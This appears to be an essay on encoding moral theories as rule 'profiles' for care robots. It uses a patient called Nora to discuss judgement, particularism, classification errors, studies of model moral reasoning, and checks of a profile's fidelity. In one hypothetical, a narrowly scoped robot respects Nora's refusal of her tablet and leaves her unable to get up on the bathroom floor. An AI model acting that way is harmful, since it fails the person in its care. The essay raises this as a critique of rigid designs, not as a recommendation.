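Theories differ in how much they lose when a machine follows their rules without having motives. John Stuart Mill, the nineteenth-century utilitarian, wrote that a man who saves someone from drowning does what is right, whether he acts from duty or hopes for a reward. A utilitarian can therefore accept a machine without motives. A Kantian profile can at best produce acts that conform to duty, like those of Kant's shopkeeper, who charges fair prices out of self-interest. Care ethics loses the most, at least in Slote's version, where a lack of empathic concern makes the act itself wrong.

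### The judgement that applies a rule

In the *Critique of Pure Reason*, Kant remarks that a doctor may know many excellent rules and still blunder in applying them, because he lacks judgement. Kant thought that people could practise judgement but that nobody could teach it as a set of rules. His reasoning makes trouble for profiles:

1. To apply a rule, an agent has to decide whether the present case falls under it.
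2. A second rule could guide that decision, but the agent would then have to decide whether the case falls under the second rule.
3. This can't go on for ever, so at some point the agent must apply a rule without another rule to guide it.
4. A profile contains only rules.
5. A profile therefore lacks something that anyone needs in order to apply the theory.

Nora's Kantian file requires the robot to respect a competent refusal. A programmer might add that a refusal is competent if Nora understands the risk, and that she understands the risk if she can state it in her own words. When the robot asks, Nora says, "I might have one of my turns," and somebody still has to decide whether that counts as stating the risk.

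Computers do reach the end of such chains. A program that compares 0.3 with 0.2 needs no further rule to determine which is larger. Kant's argument shows only that something other than a rule must take the last step, and a sensor or a trained model might be able to take it. But that sensor or model isn't part of the profile, so the conclusion still holds in a weaker form. Two homes could install the same profile with different models and treat Nora differently.

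In 1979 John McDowell argued that a good person's understanding of how to live can't be written down as a code. However carefully someone wrote the rules, there would be cases where applying them mechanically would seem wrong even to their author. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser build on this to argue that an autonomous weapon would have to replicate human moral judgement, which no program of rules can do. *Should we stop killer robots* (Philosophical Disquisitions, 2015) calls this the anti-codifiability objection. In *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics*, Seth Lazar makes the more practical argument that AI agents can now act in so many kinds of situation that nobody could write and enforce rules for all of them, any more than for people.

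Some writers conclude that machines can't have this kind of understanding because they run on rules. *Artificial virtuous agents* (Stenseke, 2021) rejects that inference and proposes machines that learn virtues from experience. A neural network does exact arithmetic at every step, but none of those steps is a rule about honesty or kindness. If McDowell is right, his argument therefore counts against profiles written as readable rules, but not against every machine.

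### Reasons that vanish or reverse

Jonathan Dancy, who defends a view called particularism, also thinks that moral principles fail because a feature that counts in favour of an act in one case may count for nothing, or count against it, in another. If you borrow a book from a friend, you normally have a reason to return it to him. But if you learn that he stole it from the library, Dancy says, you have no reason at all to give it back to him. Pleasure usually counts in favour of an act, but it counts against a public hanging, which is worse if the crowd enjoys it.

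A priority order represents the stolen book badly. If a programmer ranked "return stolen goods to their owner" above "return what you borrow", the robot would correctly take the book to the library, but it would also record an outweighed duty to the thief. If its repair rules followed Ross, who thought that a justified breach of duty still leaves something owed, the robot might then apologise to the thief.

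Lies raise a similar problem. In Stenseke (2025), *How to build nice robots*, an imaginary robot called KantBot never lies and so ruins surprise parties. A ranking that put the guests' pleasure above honesty could allow the lie about the party, but it would still count the lie as a wrong to the person whose birthday it is. Most people would say she had not been wronged. Jahn and colleagues assume that a reason usually counts the same way in every setting, so that harm counts against an act in both therapy and transport. That seems true of harm, but less clearly true of lying, pleasure or keeping what one has borrowed.

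Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge have given the best-known reply to Dancy, which is that a principle can include the conditions under which it applies. "Pleasure counts in favour of an act unless it is pleasure in someone's suffering" is still a principle, and it excludes pleasure in watching a hanging. They argue in *Principled Ethics* (2006) that practical wisdom itself involves grasping a manageable set of principles. Their reply is a good one because it shows that a rule can describe how reasons change with context.

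A principle that holds only under certain conditions helps a programmer only if she can list them. McKeever and Ridge also allow principles that end with a general clause, roughly "unless something else about the situation explains why this isn't a reason". A thoughtful person can apply that clause, but in a file it would be another string, like `universallyWillable`, that the machine can't interpret on its own.

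The list is easier to manage if the machine has only one job. If a robot only handles Nora's tablets, a programmer could probably list most of what cancels its reason to remind her: she has already taken the tablet, the doctor has stopped the prescription, or the pharmacy has sent the wrong box. Lazar agrees that restricting what agents can do reduces the need for interpretation, but thinks it would also make them much less useful. Jahn and colleagues doubt that anyone could write a complete list even for therapy.

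A narrow file also leaves out much of what the theory covers. Nora's file deals only with tablets and has no rules for promises, suicide, gratitude or dinner parties, all of which Kant's ethics covers. The robot may also fail to detect when a situation has gone beyond its one job. Suppose Nora refuses her tablet and adds that she is on the bathroom floor and can't get up. If the file dealt only with refusals, the robot could respect her decision and leave her there.

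### Who fills in the fields

Drechsler and Plump acknowledge that their guarantee depends on the classification step. In one of their examples, an assistant can steer a user towards a decision with misleading emotional pressure, or it can present the facts, make a recommendation and leave the choice to her. They explain that their reasoner prefers the honest option without any rule to distinguish good persuasion from bad. Whoever filled in the fields had already made that distinction. If the classification step marks a manipulative message as harmless, the reasoner will reason correctly but may still choose badly. They compare this with proofs about computer chips, which hold only for the chip as the engineers modelled it. The C code printed in their paper has no field for manipulation, so anyone who spotted it would have to enter it as something else, such as a violation of autonomy.

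The objection has these steps:

1. The engine's verdict is reliable only if the symbols describe the situation correctly.
2. The engine can't check the symbols.
3. It takes moral understanding to decide whether words like "manipulation" and "competent" fit a situation.
4. The profile therefore relies on moral understanding that it doesn't contain.

Because of premise 3, the argument holds even if the robot's sensors work perfectly. Stenseke points out that courage and fairness are "thick" concepts, which both describe and evaluate an act. Manipulation is another. Suppose the robot tells Nora, "Your daughter will worry if you skip this tablet." The statement is true, and it puts emotional pressure on her. Whether it manipulates her depends partly on whether her daughter's worry is a good reason to take a tablet, which no sensor can measure.

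GRACE has to classify twice. The moral module must detect from a patient's message that harm is foreseeable. The guard must then classify whether a concrete action, such as dialling a number, belongs to the permitted type "report the harm". Jahn and colleagues cite Donald Davidson's observation that one movement can be moving a finger, pulling a trigger and committing murder. In their example, the guard might reject a call to anything but an emergency number. But calling the patient's mother might sometimes be a better way to get help, and the guard would have to detect those cases too.

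Small errors also accumulate. Drechsler and Plump's engine reads six fields for each move, so a choice between two moves depends on twelve. If a classifier gets each field right 95 percent of the time and its mistakes are independent, the chance that all twelve are right is:

```
95 percent per field:   0.95^12 = 0.54
99 percent per field:   0.99^12 = 0.89
```

Many of these mistakes would leave the verdict unchanged, but a mistake about danger to life could easily reverse it.

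### How well trained models classify

A trained model could do the classifying instead, and Lazar's 2026 assessment gives this idea considerable support. Lazar thinks hand-coded machine ethics was mostly a waste of time, because until about mid-2022 no machine could perceive a situation well enough for even basic moral skill. He calls some of its proposals "obviously ludicrous", including translating the categorical imperative into a programming language, for which he cites Lindner and Bentzen's test. He now believes the most capable models are probably better at moral reasoning than the median person.

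His group's first experiment, in 2025, used only twelve short written cases. People and language models each identified the morally relevant features of a case, connected them with reasons, and argued for a conclusion. Judges who didn't know whether a person or a model had written an answer rated the models' answers at least as highly as the human ones. When the researchers added irrelevant detail to the cases, the ratings of the models' answers tended to fall relative to the human ones.

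A later experiment with 1,000 cases didn't find that weakness. The researchers asked models to list the morally relevant features of each case, then repeated the test with irrelevant detail, a surrounding chat transcript or deliberate diversions added. The lists mostly matched, although a very small model did badly on the noisy versions. This is good evidence that distraction no longer confuses capable models, but weaker evidence that their lists are right. The researchers compared each model with its own earlier answers, so a model that overlooked Nora's dizziness both times would have scored well.

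Lazar's group also re-examined MoReBench, a test in which philosophers wrote detailed marking criteria for moral cases. The best models had scored between 60 and 70 percent. When the group asked models to write the criteria themselves, the models' scores rose as high as 89 percent. Some of the original shortfall came from ambiguities in the philosophers' criteria. Lazar concludes that reasoning about a single written case is a solved or solvable problem.

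Lazar is careful not to claim too much from this. He says that anyone who has reduced a real situation to fewer than 500 words has already done almost all the work of noticing what matters. A robot in Nora's flat has to pick out her dizziness from hours of sound and video. His group has labelled 190 video clips to study this kind of perception, but he doesn't yet make definitive claims about how well models do it. He also distinguishes knowing what is right from doing it, and his experiments mostly concern knowing.

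Lazar's results on coherence matter most for profiles with thresholds. His group wrote sets of seven statements, each describing something more desirable than the one before. Models asked to put the statements in order were about 97 percent correct. The models then had to choose between each statement and various unrelated ones. A coherent model should choose the more desirable statements more often, but the best models scored only 70 to 80 percent on this test. A classifier with the same fault might rank three levels of risk correctly when it assessed them together, but place the middle one above a profile's threshold and the highest one below it when it assessed them separately.

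If classification in text is now good and still improving, the objection is much weaker as a prediction of failure. It still shows that the moral judgement happens in classifying cases. A model that can recognise manipulation and explain what is wrong with it has most of the understanding that people once hoped to write into the profile. Lazar argues that outside controls need automated moral judgement as much as the agents they control do, and this applies to GRACE's guard. The profile would still be useful for setting fixed limits and for letting Nora or her daughter find the rule they object to.

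In dismissing hand-coded ethics, Lazar also overlooks that coding a theory can teach us about the theory. The condition on maxims that Singh discovered would be worth knowing even if no machine ever ran the code.

### Picking the convenient parts

Builders also decide which parts of a theory to write down, and Stenseke accuses them of choosing what is easy to program. In the 2021 paper, he warns that those who build machines around rules or utility functions risk "cherry-picking particular features" of a theory without explaining how those features fit into the rest of an agent's thinking or into everyday moral life. Stenseke (2022), in *Interdisciplinary Confusion and Resolution in the Context of Moral Machines*, says builders' preference for duties and utility is no coincidence, since duties resemble the if-then statements of ordinary programs and utility resembles the reward in reinforcement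 learning. He counts 28 systems in the survey by Tolmeijer and colleagues that use duties, consequences or both.

Programmers' preference among ethical theories seems to have changed with their tools. Tolmeijer and colleagues, whose survey included many logic programs, listed more duty-based systems than consequence-based ones. In *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025) reviewed 172 papers on aligning AI with human values, published both before and after that survey. They found that utilitarian approaches had thrived with machine learning, while most of the duty-based papers were theoretical. The comparison is rough because the two reviews cover different fields. But programmers had changed their methods in the meantime, though philosophers hadn't refuted Kant.

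The reward that Tennant and colleagues called "deontological", for example, enforces a reasonable rule about repaying cooperation, but it doesn't penalize some acts that a Kantian would object to even though they harm nobody who had cooperated. McKinlay and colleagues repeat Stenseke's warning for systems that combine several theories. The programmer of such a system can take the parts that suit her from each theory and leave out whatever would have restrained her.

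Even an unbiased builder has to make choices. Stenseke's 2025 thesis describes a hypothetical community that agrees completely on one theory and hires experts to build a machine that follows it. The experts must interpret the theory, turn it into a way of making decisions, turn that into an algorithm, and fit the algorithm to a real environment. If each of these four steps allowed three defensible choices, the theory could lead to 81 different machines. Ethicists can advise on the interpretation and engineers on the algorithm, but few people can check all four steps.

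Stenseke (2023), in *The Use and Abuse of Normative Ethics for Moral Machines*, argues that machines lack the moral resources that justify using these theories. Unlike a machine running a profile, people who read Kant can already recognise cruelty and feel embarrassed by a broken promise, so they notice when a principle leads to an absurd conclusion. Simplifying a theory is acceptable, since every model leaves something out, but anyone who keeps the theory's name for a profile should say what is missing.

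### Four checks of fidelity

An owner who buys a "Kantian" or "utilitarian" profile needs some way to test whether it fits its label. No standard test exists, but the objections above suggest four checks.

To test the profile, its owner would collect cases on which specialists in the theory agree and compare their verdicts with the profile's. She should ask specialists rather than the general public, because a faithful profile of an unpopular theory should give unpopular answers. She would learn little from many easy cases, such as murder for fun, which almost any profile will condemn. Stenseke observes that moral theories agree far more often than they disagree, and cites Derek Parfit's attempt to show that the best versions of Kantian ethics, rule consequentialism and contractualism forbid the same acts. The useful cases are those where a rival theory would give a different answer, such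 as a false promise that makes everybody happier.

Famous dilemmas are a poor source of test cases for a profile. LaCroix (2022) argues in *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* that researchers misapply these dilemmas when they use them to benchmark machines. Philosophers designed cases like the trolley problem to bring out conflicts between intuitions, and often there is no agreed answer for a machine to match. Care ethics has few agreed verdicts, so its specialists would do better to examine what information the profile collects before it produces a decision.

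A profile should cite a reason that belongs to the theory, and that reason should affect the verdict. The owner can test this with paired cases, like those about Nora, that differ only in the fact cited as the reason. If the shopkeeper's customers could never find out that he had cheated them, a profile based on reputation would let him raise his prices and a Kantian one wouldn't. A reader should also check that the verdict follows from the principle. Genet's Kantian file contains two respectable principles, but its conclusion that a robot must serve the very drunk Mia doesn't follow from them.

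A profile should be tested on new cases, written after the builder has finished the file by somebody who has never seen it. Singh's tests of faithfulness don't qualify, because Singh adjusted the system until it passed them. Some of the new cases should remove a familiar reason, as the stolen book case does. They should all begin with a conversation or a recording rather than completed fields, so that they test the classification step too. "Undecided" should count as a better answer than a confident mistake, but a profile that is undecided about everything has also failed.

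**Declared omissions.** The file should state what it leaves out and what it takes from elsewhere. For Nora's Kantian profile, the declaration might read:

```
scope          refusals of medicine only
left out       the universal-law test, duties to oneself, the agent's motive
from outside   competence (language model), risk of harm (her doctor)
not in Kant    the 0.2 threshold, which Nora chose
disputed       whether telling her doctor requires her consent
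```

A declaration like this can't prove that a profile is faithful, and a builder may overlook or hide an omission. But it gives critics something specific to examine. For the care formula that adds up scores for relationships within a small network, the builder would have to declare that it doesn't record who depends on whom. A care ethicist would probably then object to calling the formula "care".
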